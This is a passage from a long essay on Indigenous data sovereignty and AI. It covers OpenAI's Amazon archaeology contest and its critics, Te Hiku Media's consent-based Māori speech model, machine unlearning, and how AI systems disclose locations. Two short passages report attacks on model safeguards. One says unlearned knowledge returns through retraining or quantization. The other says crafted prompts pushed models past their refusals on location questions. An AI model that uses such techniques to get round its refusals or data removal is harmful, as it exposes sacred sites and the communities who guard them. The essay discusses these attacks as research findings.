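The Brazilian Society of Archaeology (SAB) wrote to Brazil's authorities and scientists on 26 May 2025, eleven days after the contest opened. SAB's *Ofício n˚ 08/2025* (2025) accepts that the contest may have been well-intentioned but makes five main objections.

**Illegal research.** The society feared that the contest, which OpenAI had advertised by saying that "anyone can conduct archaeological research", would encourage people to break Brazilian law. The federal heritage institute, IPHAN, regulates archaeological research in Brazil, and a 2018 law reserves the profession for people with particular qualifications or experience. These rules plainly cover anyone who digs, but it is less clear that they cover someone in another country who looks at a satellite image at home. Bruna Rocha, the society's president, has since argued that Brazilian law already provides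 for research with satellite images and laser scans. Her comments appear in *'Colonialismo científico' sobre povos originários* (Schanner, 2026), an article for the Russian state-owned outlet Sputnik Brasil.

Stories about lost cities with fanciful origins were already circulating in the region, and according to SAB, they play down the work of professional teams that have documented how long Indigenous peoples have lived in the Amazon. A story that credits an earthwork to a vanished civilisation denies credit to the peoples whose ancestors may have built it. OpenAI named the contest after the Lost City of Z, though its guide acknowledged that the city might be a myth.

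OpenAI had promised the winners a chance to check their finds on the ground with local archaeologists, subject to permits. The society saw no sign that IPHAN knew about this plan, that OpenAI had partnered with any local archaeologists, or that anyone had explained who would pay for the fieldwork.

The society was even more worried that OpenAI had not mentioned the need for free, prior and informed consultation with communities in the territories that entrants would search. In its view, this duty applies even to remote-sensing data, which satellites and aircraft collect from a distance. It cited Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization, a treaty that Brazil has joined. In its letter, the society warned that many of these territories are under threat, and that using data about them without consent could irreversibly harm people's safety and survival.

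The announced judging panel included a "mystery AI leader" but no specialists in the Amazon or representatives of local communities. OpenAI planned to present the finalists' discoveries on a livestream before experts had verified them. The archaeologists Sarah Parcak, who works mainly on Egypt, and Chris Fisher, who specializes in Mesoamerica, later spoke publicly as judges. Both have long experience of finding sites from the air, but neither could speak for the people who live near the Amazon sites.

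The objection about consultation is the most far-reaching, because better judges or proper digging permits would not have resolved it. It means a community should have a say before an outsider analyses an image of its forest, even if the outsider never goes there. This fits the broad definition of Indigenous data but goes further than most users of satellite images would expect.

### A demand to stop, and the replies

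Brazil's ministry for Indigenous peoples demanded that OpenAI halt the contest until it had clarified its aims, according to a *National Geographic* article that cites the journal *Science* (Ravindranath, 2025, *Where should archaeologists dig next?*). The contest went ahead, and OpenAI announced the winners on 28 August 2025.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Ravindranath that the company was following local laws and engaging with local institutions, so that all the data entrants used was already public. The spokesperson didn't name the institutions. A data provider can confirm whether a file is public, but talking to one isn't the same as consulting the people on the land.

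Parcak added that the datasets OpenAI offered to entrants left out any areas known to contain uncontacted Indigenous groups. This precaution was important because contact with outsiders can bring fatal diseases to such groups. But entrants could also use other public data, and the areas that remained might contain groups that outsiders don't know about. The precaution also did nothing for the many Indigenous communities in regular contact with the state, which are the ones OpenAI could have consulted.

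The judges' strongest argument was that sites are disappearing before anyone records them. Fisher said there is "a very limited period of time to document the Earth" before it fundamentally changes, and OpenAI cited deforestation and development on its page. In November 2021, for example, inspectors in the Brazilian Amazon found broken pottery on the surface of a field where someone preparing to plant soy had ploughed through a geoglyph, a large geometric earthwork, and filled its ditches with soil.

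Parcak and Fisher also said that contests like this could open archaeology to non-experts. They expected more such contests as US federal funding for archaeology dries up, and Parcak thought archaeologists would have to ask themselves where they were willing to go for support. This describes the researchers' problem fairly, but a community near a site might reasonably answer that its consent shouldn't depend on an archaeologist's budget.

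### Sixty-seven unvisited patches

The winning team, a trio called Black Bean, picked out 67 patches of forest, each about a square mile (2.6 square kilometres). They trained models on public laser scans, satellite images and elevation data. According to Ravindranath, they then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to learn the pattern of known sites and look for similar places elsewhere, mainly in Brazil. The judges liked how the team merged its datasets and thought others could easily repeat the method. Parcak said it closely resembled what remote-sensing specialists do.

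Many of the patches were near water. Yao Zhao, a member of the team, took this as a sign that the results made sense, because ancient settlements tended to grow up near rivers. But if archaeologists in the Amazon have mostly travelled by river, the known sites will be near rivers too, and a model that learned from them would favour riverbanks regardless of where people had lived. The pattern is consistent with both explanations.

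Only fieldwork can show whether the patches contain anything. In August 2025, the team planned to share its work with archaeologists and geologists but had no plans to visit. Zhao said they would first think very carefully about how not to disturb the people in the area. As of early December 2026, no one seems to have reported visiting any of the 67 patches, so they remain predictions. At Abu Ghraib, fieldwork confirmed only half of the model's suggestions.

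Even a few confirmed sites wouldn't prove much. Archaeology Magazine's *Hundreds of Geoglyphs Discovered in Amazon Rainforest* (2026) describes a laser survey in western Brazil that detected nearly 400 earthworks in a little over 1,700 square miles. The number of earthworks that 67 one-square-mile patches would contain on average, if someone placed them at random in that survey area, is about:

67 × 400 / 1,700 ≈ 16

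The survey area may be unusually rich in sites, in which case random patches elsewhere would contain fewer. Still, the winning method would have to do clearly better than choosing random patches in similar terrain before anyone could say it works.

The patches are useful to a looter even if they're often wrong. Each covers about 1/150 of the area of a square in the Digital Index. Searching dense forest is slow and expensive, but a looter with a list of 67 small areas has much less ground to cover than one with a map of the Amazon.

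### The investigation in 2026

A year after the contest closed, Brazil's federal prosecutors, known as the MPF, decided to investigate OpenAI over a "treasure hunt", Bonin (2026) reported on 11 July in *MPF decide investigada dona do ChatGPT por 'caça ao tesouro' na Amazônia*. The MPF is independent of the government, and its duties include defending Indigenous rights and public heritage. According to Schanner, the prosecutors were concerned that the contest could expose unexplored areas to looting and the illegal trade in artefacts. IPHAN and the office of Brazil's attorney general had also taken an interest. Neither article reports a finding that OpenAI broke the law, and no outcome appears to have been public by early December 2026.

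The trade that worries the prosecutors does exist. In November 2026, they opened a separate inquiry into how a funerary urn, apparently from the island of Marajó at the mouth of the Amazon, had reached a German auction house. The urn has no known connection to the contest. *MPF quer saber como urna funerária do Marajó* (Gullino, 2026) reports that the prosecutors want to know whether the urn's stated origin is true and whether anyone authorised its export.

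No one has documented a looted site, an illegal dig or an intrusion into a community that resulted from the contest. This is only weak evidence that the contest was harmless, because nobody seems to be monitoring the places that entrants identified. But a claim that the contest caused looting would go beyond the evidence, and the prosecutors' reported concern is about risk.

Rocha told Schanner that publishing research about these peoples without consulting them permits a kind of invasion and "scientific colonialism". On this view, outsiders wronged the residents by searching their territories and discussing the results without them, whether or not looting followed. People who count only physical or financial damage will reject this view, but it would be obvious to peoples such as the Tsimshian, whose law treats knowledge itself as something a stranger can take.

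### Was the information already public?

OpenAI's defence is probably accurate about the data that entrants started with. No critic has identified a stolen or confidential record that an entrant used, and the rules required public sources. Rocha herself acknowledged to Schanner that the contest used public data. Caio Almendra, a co-founder of a Brazilian data science institute, made the same point in Schanner's article and added that Brazil could have used the data too. He thought OpenAI's advantage was its capacity to refine the data, and that the case showed that Brazil lacked the tools and computing power to do the same.

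Public data can reveal a place that nobody has published, and the contest depended on this. A fifth of the points were for novelty, and the rubric's test was whether the entrant had found something "genuinely new or clever". OpenAI could hardly reward people for finding unknown places and also maintain that it had revealed nothing. If a prediction is right, publishing it gives outsiders the site's location for the first time. This disclosure is the more serious objection, and the defence that the models were given public data does not answer it.

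Public data also comes from people who collected it for other purposes. The guide's example of two sources to combine was GEDI, a NASA instrument that measures forest structure, and TerraBrasilis, which publishes Brazil's deforestation maps. A community might be glad that the state watches its forest from space, because the images help catch illegal loggers, without having agreed to a search for its ancestors' villages. The travellers who wrote the colonial diaries seldom needed their guides' permission to publish what the guides told them.

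"Unknown" can also mean that a place is missing from the records a searcher checked. In November 2026, a Google researcher announced that AI agents had found an unreported Maya site in Mexico. Parcak pointed out in *AI-Pilled Tech Bro Claims His Agents Found an Ancient Maya Site* (Tangermann, 2026) that archaeologists had already published it. The Mexican government's database didn't include the site. If a database can lack a site that archaeologists have published, it can easily lack one that only the neighbouring villages know about. Those villagers may have had reasons to keep quiet, and an entrant who checked only public sources would never have learned them.

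OpenAI has a good practical defence. The search area covered millions of square kilometres and the homes of hundreds of Indigenous groups, so an entrant couldn't know which groups to approach until the model had picked out a place. A rule requiring consent before anyone analysed an image of Indigenous land for any purpose would also apply to the scientists who map illegal clearing, and some communities would be worse off.

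This argument counts against having to consult everyone before looking, but it doesn't justify publishing the results without consulting anyone. OpenAI could have worked out the rules with Indigenous organisations in the region before the contest opened. It could have had entrants send coordinates privately to the judges and show the public only the large map squares containing the sites. It could also have given points for a credible plan to approach the community concerned. The judges could still have compared the methods. These changes would not have satisfied SAB, which wanted consultation before anyone used the images, but they would have given communities a decision to make before their places became public.

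### Amazônia Revelada

A Brazilian project, Amazônia Revelada ("Amazonia Revealed"), also uses laser scans to find archaeological remains under the forest. According to Regattieri, it works through formal partnerships with communities and has legal recognition from IPHAN. Researchers walk the land with local people, who contribute observations and help document traces of how earlier generations lived there. Regattieri contrasts this with OpenAI's contest, which started without engagement, ethical review or any way for communities to take part.

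The two efforts use similar technology but differ mainly in who takes part and when. A resident can tell a researcher what a shape in the scan is, which may save a wasted trip, and can ask the team to leave a place off the map. Contestants on another continent have no resident to consult. IPHAN, the heritage institute, also knows about the researchers' work from the start because it is involved, but it had no visible part in OpenAI's contest.

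Regattieri presents the project as a model but doesn't explain how consent works in practice. The essay gives no examples of a community refusing a scan and doesn't specify who keeps the raw data or decides what to publish. Under the OCAP principles, a community that took part in every walk but had no copy of the scans would still lack possession. IPHAN's recognition doesn't establish consent either, because a state permit doesn't show that a people agreed.

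Partnership is also slow. A team that walks the land with each community will cover far less forest in a year than 2,500 teams can search on their computers in six weeks, and farmers may plough up some sites in the meantime. But a predicted site gains no protection until someone visits it, confirms it and persuades the authorities or the landholder to leave it alone. In much of the Amazon, this takes the cooperation of the people who live there, and a project that began by asking them is more likely to get it.

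## Can consent govern a model that has already been trained?

Consent works best before a developer trains a model. Afterwards, a community that objects often can't find out whether the developer used its material, and the developer has no reliable way to remove it from the model. A 2026 article in the UN Chronicle, a United Nations magazine, calls for consent throughout an AI system's life, from design to revision, and argues that some knowledge should stay undigitised.

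The story of the spring from the 1986 recording can show at which stages of a model's development and use consent is still possible. Suppose an anthropologist had already printed a version in 1935, with a description of the path to the water. The book names the man who told the story, but the anthropologist never asked his people whether strangers could read it.

### From a printed page to a training set

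The first step in the story's path to a model's training data is a library scanning the book. Under CARE, the library should find out whose story it is, seek collective consent and record any limits on reuse before it puts the scan online. It can already do this, because it can keep the file offline while it asks.

Ethnographers often didn't ask for consent. UBC Indigenous Initiatives points out that research has only recently required informed consent, and the requirement is hard to apply to old ethnographies. The man who could have refused an ethnographer in 1935 is dead, and a refusal today would come after the material has been in print for decades. The community can ask a library to withdraw its scan of the book, but other libraries may have scanned it too.

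Next, a crawler, a program that follows links and copies pages, collects the scan. The community should be able to refuse this too. The usual way is a file called robots.txt, in which a website's owner asks named crawlers to stay away from certain pages. The Internet Engineering Task Force made clear in its 2022 standard for these files that they don't control access, so a crawler can ignore the file and copy the page anyway.

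The community would have little control even if crawlers obeyed robots.txt. The library writes that file, so the community can't opt out on its own. The file's rules apply to web addresses, so the library can use them to ask crawlers to skip a whole book, but not to specify that a story is only for women or only for winter. A Traditional Knowledge Label can indicate those restrictions, but crawlers don't have to read it.

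Most of the traffic to Open Context, the archaeology publisher, comes from bots, and Kansa and Kansa report that managing them takes up a large share of the team's programming and maintenance work. Open Context can't block them all because people find its records through search engines, and it provides site maps and structured descriptions to help crawlers. An archive that blocked every bot would also be harder for a community's own members to find.

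Open Context's only feature for culturally sensitive material is a warning that people must accept before they see records of ancestral human remains, and the site has no equivalent for bots.

After the crawl, a developer filters the copied pages and combines them into a training set. The developer may never have visited the library's website, because many developers use collections such as Common Crawl, a free collection of pages from across the web. If the story is in an old copy of that collection, a new robots.txt file won't remove it. Kansa and Kansa add that anyone may use Common Crawl, but only organisations with large budgets can train a large language model on it, so open access benefits them most.

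The CARE requirement to record provenance and consent applies at this stage, and a developer building a small dataset can meet it. The data.govt.nz guide *Maori data and AI guidance for business* advises companies to identify Māori data, work with Māori to describe it, and document how their AI uses it. With a training set of billions of pages, a developer would have to recognise that, for example, a paragraph in a 1935 book is somebody's story, then work out whose it is. Nobody appears to do this at that scale. UN News (2025) reports that AI datasets regularly include Indigenous knowledge without consent, but no reliable count seems to exist.

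Developers may answer that they used only data that was open to everyone. Pursuit's *AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them* argues that harvesting open data violates free, prior and informed consent. This disagreement can arise even within a single careful project. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) describes a project that recorded speech using picture prompts designed by Goorlil Consulting, an Indigenous-owned consultancy. The project also used YouTube videos to write its transcription guidelines, relying on YouTube's terms, under which uploaders license their videos to other users. The risk was low because the guidelines contain no personal details. But an uploader who accepts a website's terms can't consent on behalf of an elder in the video or the elder's community.

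### What the weights keep

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the training text well. The weights contain no separate entry for the spring and no list of sources. But models can still memorise passages. *LLM Harms* (2025), a survey of the risks of language models, cites a figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter, or weight. If that is roughly how much a model can memorise, one with 10 billion parameters could hold:

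10,000,000,000 × 3.6 ÷ 8 = 4,500,000,000 bytes

Developers train 4.5-gigabyte models on thousands of times that much text, so the models can't store most passages word for word. They are most likely to store passages that appear many times in the training set. A story from one obscure book might leave only a weak association between the names of a spring and a valley, but that could be enough for a model to mark the right valley on a map.

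When someone asks the model about the spring, the principles require the answer to respect the limits that came with the story. The model usually cannot do this. Kansa and Kansa note that large language models keep poor track of where information came from. Open Context publishes most of its data under a licence that requires only credit, but even that is hard to give in an answer based on patterns from thousands of documents. A chatbot that searches the web can link to a source, but the link would probably lead to the library's scan rather than to the people whose story it is. The company could still program the chatbot to withhold the location, even if the weights contain it.

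Suppose the chatbot does answer, and a travel writer puts the answer in a blog post. The next crawler collects the post, and a later model trains on it. The post doesn't mention the book, so a developer who had removed the 1935 scan from the training set would miss the post. If the first model had confused the spring with another one nearby, the error would spread too, much like the merged Seven Sisters episode in the painting's documentation. The principles would require the limits on the story to follow it into the blog post, and nobody can currently ensure that.

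*LLM Harms* describes a proposal to attach detailed provenance tags to training data so that a later deletion request reaches every version of a model made from it. Tags would help with a new model if its developer used them from the start, but they can't recover the history of pages that developers collected without them.

### Can a developer remove a story from a model?

In *Māori language governance & removal*, a public discussion on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the user mmitchell proposed working with Māori to clarify how others may use their data, and retraining OpenAI's speech-to-text model, Whisper, without the Māori recordings. OpenAI had released Whisper in September 2022 after training it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. This included 1,381 hours of te reo Māori, the Māori language, according to *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns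 languages* (Chandran, 2023).

Sanchit Gandhi of Hugging Face replied that the platform had the model but not the training data. Only OpenAI had the data, so only OpenAI could retrain. Gandhi suggested stopping the model from producing Māori instead. Before Whisper transcribes a recording, it gives every language a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If z is a language's score, the probability of Māori is:

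p(Māori) = e^z(Māori) ÷ (sum of e^z over all languages)

Setting Whisper's score for Māori to minus infinity gives the language a probability of zero, so the model never chooses it. The setting doesn't change the model's weights, and anyone who has downloaded Whisper can leave it out. It would also deprive Māori speakers of a tool without returning anything to them. Keoni Mahelona, a technologist at the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, joined the discussion to explain that he and his colleagues wanted to know what the data was, where it came from and how OpenAI had obtained it, and that they were not asking for access to it.

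Retraining from scratch without the story is the only method that clearly removes its influence, provided the developer finds every copy. For a large model, this can cost millions of dollars. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes a cheaper method, in which the developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains a small model on each, and combines their answers. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the model that used it.

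This works well if the document appears once. If the developer has spread 30 copies of the story at random over 20 parts, the expected number of parts with at least one copy is:

20 × (1 − (19/20)³⁰) ≈ 15.7

The developer would have to retrain about 16 of the 20 models, which saves little. Splitting the data can also make the combined system less accurate, and it doesn't help with a model already trained without it.

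Researchers have developed approximate unlearning, in which a developer trains a finished model a little further so that it gets worse at the unwanted material but keeps its other abilities. It is hard to tell whether this removes the information or only makes it harder to reach. Deeb and Roger tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and asked about the others, which nobody could have guessed from the first group. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the other facts, when they should have done badly if the information had been removed.

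*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) reports a simpler way to bring back unlearned text. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, and people routinely use it to fit a model on a smaller computer. Models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve their other abilities retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After quantization to four bits per weight, they retained 83%.

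Both results are from 2024, and later methods may be more thorough. Both attacks require some access to the weights or permission to retrain the model, so approximate unlearning could give more protection when a company keeps the model on its own servers. Unlearning does not affect copies of the original model that people have already downloaded. A developer who promises a community that its story is gone would need to show that attacks like these do not recover it, and the community might have to tell the developer what the story says to make that test possible.

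### How Te Hiku Media built its own speech model

Te Hiku Media, the broadcaster where Mahelona works, has kept control of a model by building it itself. It is a tribal radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, and its work is about language rather than location. Duncan, Leoni and colleagues explain in *Fit for our purpose, not yours* that the station has broadcast interviews with native-speaking elders since the 1990s, and that these recordings and its later radio programmes form the largest archive in the tribal radio network. The team wanted software to transcribe the archive so that more people could use it, and data sovereignty principles required them to train the software on recordings they had permission to use.

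The station, Te Hiku, first explained the project to elders, who came in to read phrases aloud. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, it then ran a public campaign that signed up more than 2,500 people. In ten days, they read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of speech. The volunteers knew the purpose of the recordings and consented to the training before it began, under a licence that required Te Hiku to use the recordings only for the benefit of Māori.

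Duncan and colleagues report that Te Hiku's first model used nearly 400 hours of labelled speech. OpenAI collected about three and a half times as much Māori audio for Whisper without asking. Te Hiku's later model handles both Māori and New Zealand English and has 120 million parameters, compared with 1,550 million in the largest version of Whisper.

The team measures accuracy by word error rate. If a correct transcript has N words, and the software substitutes S of them, deletes D and inserts I extra ones, the rate is:

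(S + D + I) ÷ N

Te Hiku's rate fell from 27% in the first version to 10%. The team measured this on its own test set, Te Taumata, because it found the Māori part of FLEURS, the standard multilingual test, poor. That part has only four speakers, two of whom pronounce the language badly. Its sentences are translations from Wikipedia and mention Māori people four times, always in connection with their arrival in New Zealand. Te Taumata has 37 speakers, including four native speakers born before 1930.

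Because the community set the goal, it could also decide what to give up. Elders' speech was the priority, so the team accepted slightly worse results for younger speakers and for recordings that mix Māori and English. As the model got better at elders' speech, its score on FLEURS, the standard test, got worse, so a company that judged it by that test would have thought it was deteriorating.

Te Hiku does not publish its recordings, its model or its test set. This protects them from copying, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the 10% figure. Duncan and colleagues offer to collaborate with others who work on Māori speech, which is a reasonable compromise for a test set that contains elders' life stories.

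### What the guardianship licence controls

Volunteers made their recordings under a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. Papa Reo, Te Hiku's language technology project, has published a version for its speech service. It protects the recordings, the models derived from them, and the tools built from both. Te Hiku may let people use the tools if their intentions fit Māori customs and values. Kukutai (2024) reports that the licence prohibits using the service for surveillance or tracking, or to build collections of Māori language data. Under this last ban, customers may not use Te Hiku's transcripts to train a competing model.

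Te Hiku can enforce these terms because it has physical control, which the OCAP principles call possession. Customers send in audio and get back text but never receive the weights, and Te Hiku can cut off their access if they break the rules. This control can still fail. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022), a set of conference slides, lists collaborators' passwords as a weak point and recommends a second login check.

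Te Hiku Media's terms also protect people who use its tools. Under the licence for Kaituhi, its transcription service, whoever submits a recording remains its guardian and may let Te Hiku use it to improve the service, if the customs attached to the recording allow this. The licence allows for files with different rules, whereas many commercial services ask one person to accept the same terms for every file.

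Others have adopted this approach. *The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Database* (2022) describes a dataset that researchers made in consultation with Te Hiku and placed under its licence. The computer scientist Te Taka Keegan decided against publicly releasing a synthetic Māori voice and is discussing its guardianship with Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, the speaker's three tribes. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) quotes Keegan's view that the tribes should be the guardians "rather than the university". The company Catalyst IT donated a year of hosting and computing power. The tribes will need another source after that, because guardians who can't pay for a server may have to hand the model to someone who can.

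The licence doesn't bind anyone who never agreed to it. OpenAI didn't need Te Hiku's service to collect Māori speech, because other recordings were online. *Power to the People?*, a 2022 account of participatory AI, reports that Māori had to take steps to keep companies from getting the campaign's recordings. Those steps protected the recordings Te Hiku held, but couldn't protect the language as a whole.

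Most of the method would also work for stories about places. A community could record its own stories, train or adapt a small model on its own computer, and decide who may use it. But consent would be harder to obtain, because someone who tells a clan's story may need the clan's agreement, while a volunteer who reads a prepared phrase reveals little besides a voice. The output is also more dangerous, because a model that answers questions about places could reveal the facts the community wants to protect, whereas a speech model can transcribe a stranger's words without revealing anything an elder said in the training recordings.

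Te Hiku's archive already contains some of this knowledge. In *How a Māori Radio Station Became an AI Pioneer*, Krug recounts a talk by Peter-Lucas Jones, the station's chief executive, about recordings of elders describing mountains, rivers and traditional medicines. Transcribing the recordings makes them searchable by place name, which helps the tribes but would also help anyone else who obtained the text. Te Hiku runs its own transcription software, so it can make the archive searchable without first sending it to an outside company.

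### A detector that could also be an index

A community can't ask a developer to leave out a story unless it knows where the story has appeared. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which publishes resources on a family of Indigenous languages in Canada, discovered that someone had improperly extracted its data, and it demanded that AI repositories delete the data. Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026) mention this case in *IKTRACE* but don't say whether the repositories complied. They have built software that could help communities find such material by searching academic literature for references to Indigenous knowledge.

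Inuit partners helped to define what the software looks for. At a January 2024 workshop in Cambridge Bay, in the Canadian Arctic, they discussed muskoxen and their place in Inuit life with researchers. From this and later conversations came a list of nine domains, including governance, food and land. The team then ran three methods on 417 open-access articles and reports, about 31,000 pages in all, which mostly concern Arctic wildlife and pollution:

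1. A name-finding model picked out more than 100,000 references to people, organisations, regions and kinds of knowledge.
2. A second model turned sentences into lists of numbers and compared them with typical terms for 11 categories, such as whether a text presents a community as active or passive. It found more than 6,500 matches.
3. A language model filled in ten fields for each page, including "traditional territory", "conservation location" and "Indigenous person". It produced more than 64,000 entries.

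An expert who works closely with Indigenous communities checked 20% of the references that the name-finding model returned and accepted 94.87% of those. This measures the model's precision, the share of its results that are correct, but not its recall, the share of all relevant references that it finds. If a report contained 100 relevant references and the model returned 40 results, 38 of them correct, its precision would be 95% but its recall only 38%. A community that relied on the model to find every copy of a story would need to know its recall, which Azin and colleagues don't report.

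The sentence matches were less accurate. Three experts checked 105 of them and judged that 68 (65%) were in the right category and 82 (78%) would be useful to communities. The team gives no accuracy figure for the language model's entries but reports that some contained invented or wrongly attributed relationships. No community has checked the results yet, but the team plans that as the next step.

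The software stores its finds in a searchable database that links terms to their source documents. Reading 31,000 pages at two minutes each would take a person more than 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. With the database, someone could look up a territory and go straight to the relevant documents. This would help a community find and correct what outsiders had written about it, but it would also help a looter, or a developer who wanted Indigenous material for a training set.

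Azin and colleagues don't discuss this risk. It is probably low for their collection, since reports on pollution and wildlife seldom describe sacred sites, and they see using existing literature as a way to exclude sacred and undocumented knowledge. But this safeguard works only if nobody has published the sacred knowledge, and the anthropologist of 1935 did. The team has made its data and implementation details public, so someone else could apply the method to a library of old ethnographies, where the fields for people and territories would be much more sensitive.

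A safer arrangement would give the community the results before anyone else and let it decide what to make public. It might publish a finding aid that shows which documents mention the community but not the passages or places. The community would also need to run the software on its own computers. The third method in the IKTRACE project used a company's cloud service, which was reasonable for public reports but would be a poor choice for an unpublished archive.

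### Does authority over data extend to inferences?

All these methods of control depend on a record, such as a book, a recording or a dataset. An inferred location may not come from any such record, in which case the community would have no licence to enforce and the developer would have nothing to make the model unlearn. The community's claim would then depend on whether its authority over data extends to what others infer.

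There is a good case that a community's right to refuse consent extends to locations a model infers. The definition of Indigenous data is broad enough to cover them, and a visitor who tramples a sacred spring does the same damage whether its location was copied or calculated. If inferences were exempt, a company that a community had refused to give a location could buy satellite images, infer the location and publish it, so refusing would do little to keep it private.

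Te Hiku's staff made a related argument about models when they criticised OpenAI's use of Māori recordings in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). One of their questions, quoted by Willison (2023), was "who gave them the right to create a derived work from that data". Te Hiku's licence also covers models derived from its recordings. Taiuru goes further in his *AI and data governance* slides, extending Māori authority to code, servers and models.

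These arguments concern things made from Māori data, so they support a claim over an inference only if the system learned from the community's material. In principle, a developer could test this by training two models that differ only in whether the training set includes the story. If only the model trained on the story could find the spring, the answer would depend on the story. If both could find it, the community would need some other basis for its claim. For a large model, the test would cost as much as retraining, so nobody is likely to run it for one story.

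Some Māori ideas about data could provide that other basis. Hill reports that Amber Craig describes information as a living treasure with its own genealogy, which people look after but do not own. On this view, it seems natural to ask what an inference descends from. A satellite image of the spring comes from the land, so the people responsible for the land could be responsible for the image too. Jones similarly says "data is like land" in IC Magazine's *Indigenous Futures in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and warns that Indigenous people without control of their data will be landless in the digital world.

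The first objection to requiring a community's consent for conclusions about its land is that the requirement would cover too much. A hydrologist who maps every spring in a region produces information about Indigenous land, and so does a hiker who works out from a map where to find water. If every such conclusion needed consent, the community would have authority over ordinary reasoning about the physical world. Few people outside the community would accept that, and the community would receive more requests than it could answer.

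Consent is also supposed to come before a search, but a searcher may not know whom to ask until the search has found something, as in OpenAI's contest. If the community tried to warn searchers off by listing the places that nobody may look for, the list would reveal those places.

Two peoples may also disagree about a place. If one could forbid any inference about the spring, it could stop the other from using satellite images to support its own land claim. A system might also wrongly put the spring in a neighbouring people's territory, where visitors could damage something else. The neighbours would suffer from the mistake even though authority over the story would belong to the people whose story it is.

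These objections are much weaker against a right to control what people do with a result than against a right to control what they work out. The hydrologist can map the region's springs without labelling one as sacred. A company can delete a location that its system has inferred, or keep it private while it contacts the people concerned. Requiring consent before publication also solves the problem of timing, because by then the searcher knows which place to ask about.

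The strength of the claim should also depend on what data the system used to make the inference. If it used a community's recording, the community should have a say over how the recording is used and over anything the system reveals from it. If the system used only satellite images and maps, the community's claim is mainly about disclosure and the harm it could do. Some people would want more, including the Brazilian archaeologists who argued that consultation should come before anyone analyses remote-sensing data. Their position makes most sense when someone sets out to search a particular people's territory for cultural sites, because they know from the start whom to ask.

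## Who decides which locations an AI system tells its users?

The companies that develop AI models and build products on them make most decisions about which locations users can learn. Communities with authority over a place usually have no part in those decisions. This matters because a community's strongest claim over a location that an AI system has inferred concerns what people do with it, and a chatbot discloses the location when it answers a stranger's question.

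### Six parties to one answer

Suppose a visitor posts a photo of a rock-art panel online, and a stranger uploads a copy to a travel app and asks where the panel is. The answer depends first on the developer, which chose the training data and trained the model to answer or refuse such questions. The travel company then adds its own instructions. It can also filter out coordinates or connect the model to a map search that makes the answers more precise.

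The website that hosts the picture can delete its location tag, block crawlers or take the picture down. But the host may want the location too. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?*, a report from a joint project with three universities, warns that social media platforms might make money from locations they infer. If the panel has an official record, the people who run the state register decide who can see that record and how precise the location is in the public version.

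The stranger decides what to ask, whether to try another model after a refusal, and whether to go to the panel. The community controls its own recordings and maps and can ask others to be careful, but it can't edit the visitor's picture or change the app's instructions. It will probably never know that the stranger asked.

Communities seldom get a say earlier either. In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) catalogued 131 AI projects that gave affected people some influence over a system. Those people most often helped define the problem, evaluate the system or govern it, rather than develop or train the model. Developers teach a model which questions to refuse during training.

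### What do the developers' rules protect?

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, do not mention geolocation or cultural, sacred or Indigenous places. Their privacy section forbids users from collecting or distributing "individuals' private or sensitive information" without authorization. The location of a burial ground is not an individual's information, so this rule would not normally cover it.

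Other parts of the policies could apply to a looter. OpenAI bans using its services for illicit activities, destroying other people's property or interfering with human rights. A community could argue that exposing a ceremonial site interferes with its members' right to practise their religion. But these rules depend on what the user intends, and a looter can ask "Where was this taken?" without revealing their intent.

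Anthropic's published rules on location also concern people. Gizmodo quotes a clause that forbids customers to "target or track a person's physical location" without consent, and Anthropic lists surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring among the uses it restricts. *Provision record* (2026), from the policy-tracking website ConductAtlas, reproduces another clause, which forbids violating privacy rights "as defined by applicable privacy laws". Because that clause relies on privacy law, it leaves out the same places that the law does. None of these clauses would apply to a picture of a rock-art panel with nobody in it.

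A usage policy governs what users may do, not what a model will answer. Developers train models to refuse some questions about location, but in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) got around these refusals with carefully written prompts that raised the models' response rate to 100%.

### Contextual integrity and the rock-art panel

Contextual integrity is the theory that sharing information is right or wrong according to the norms of the setting it came from. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed it to explain why people who have shared a fact may still object when someone else passes it on. For example, a patient expects a doctor to discuss an illness with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer.

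The theory describes each flow of information by its subject, its sender, its recipient, the type of information, and the condition on which the sender passes it on. Suppose a custodian took the visitor to the rock-art panel, allowed one photograph and asked the visitor not to tell anyone where the panel was. The subject is the community whose law governs the panel. The custodian is the sender, the visitor is the recipient, and the type of information is the panel's location. The condition is that the visitor keeps the location secret.

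When the travel app works out the location for a stranger, the subject and the type of information are the same, but the sender is now a company, the recipient could be anyone, and the condition is gone. The app's answer breaks the norm under which the visitor learned the location, even if the custodian was happy for the visitor to post the picture. If the community had instead put up a signpost to the panel, the same answer would break no norm. The photographs in the two cases could be identical, so a model that has only the image can't distinguish them.

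Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, used the theory of contextual integrity to build a test of 1,200 photographs, most of them from Flickr. Annotators first answered six questions about each photograph, such as whether the photographer meant to show the location and whether anyone's face was visible. They then assigned it one of three levels of detail: withhold the location, give the country or city, or give the exact place.

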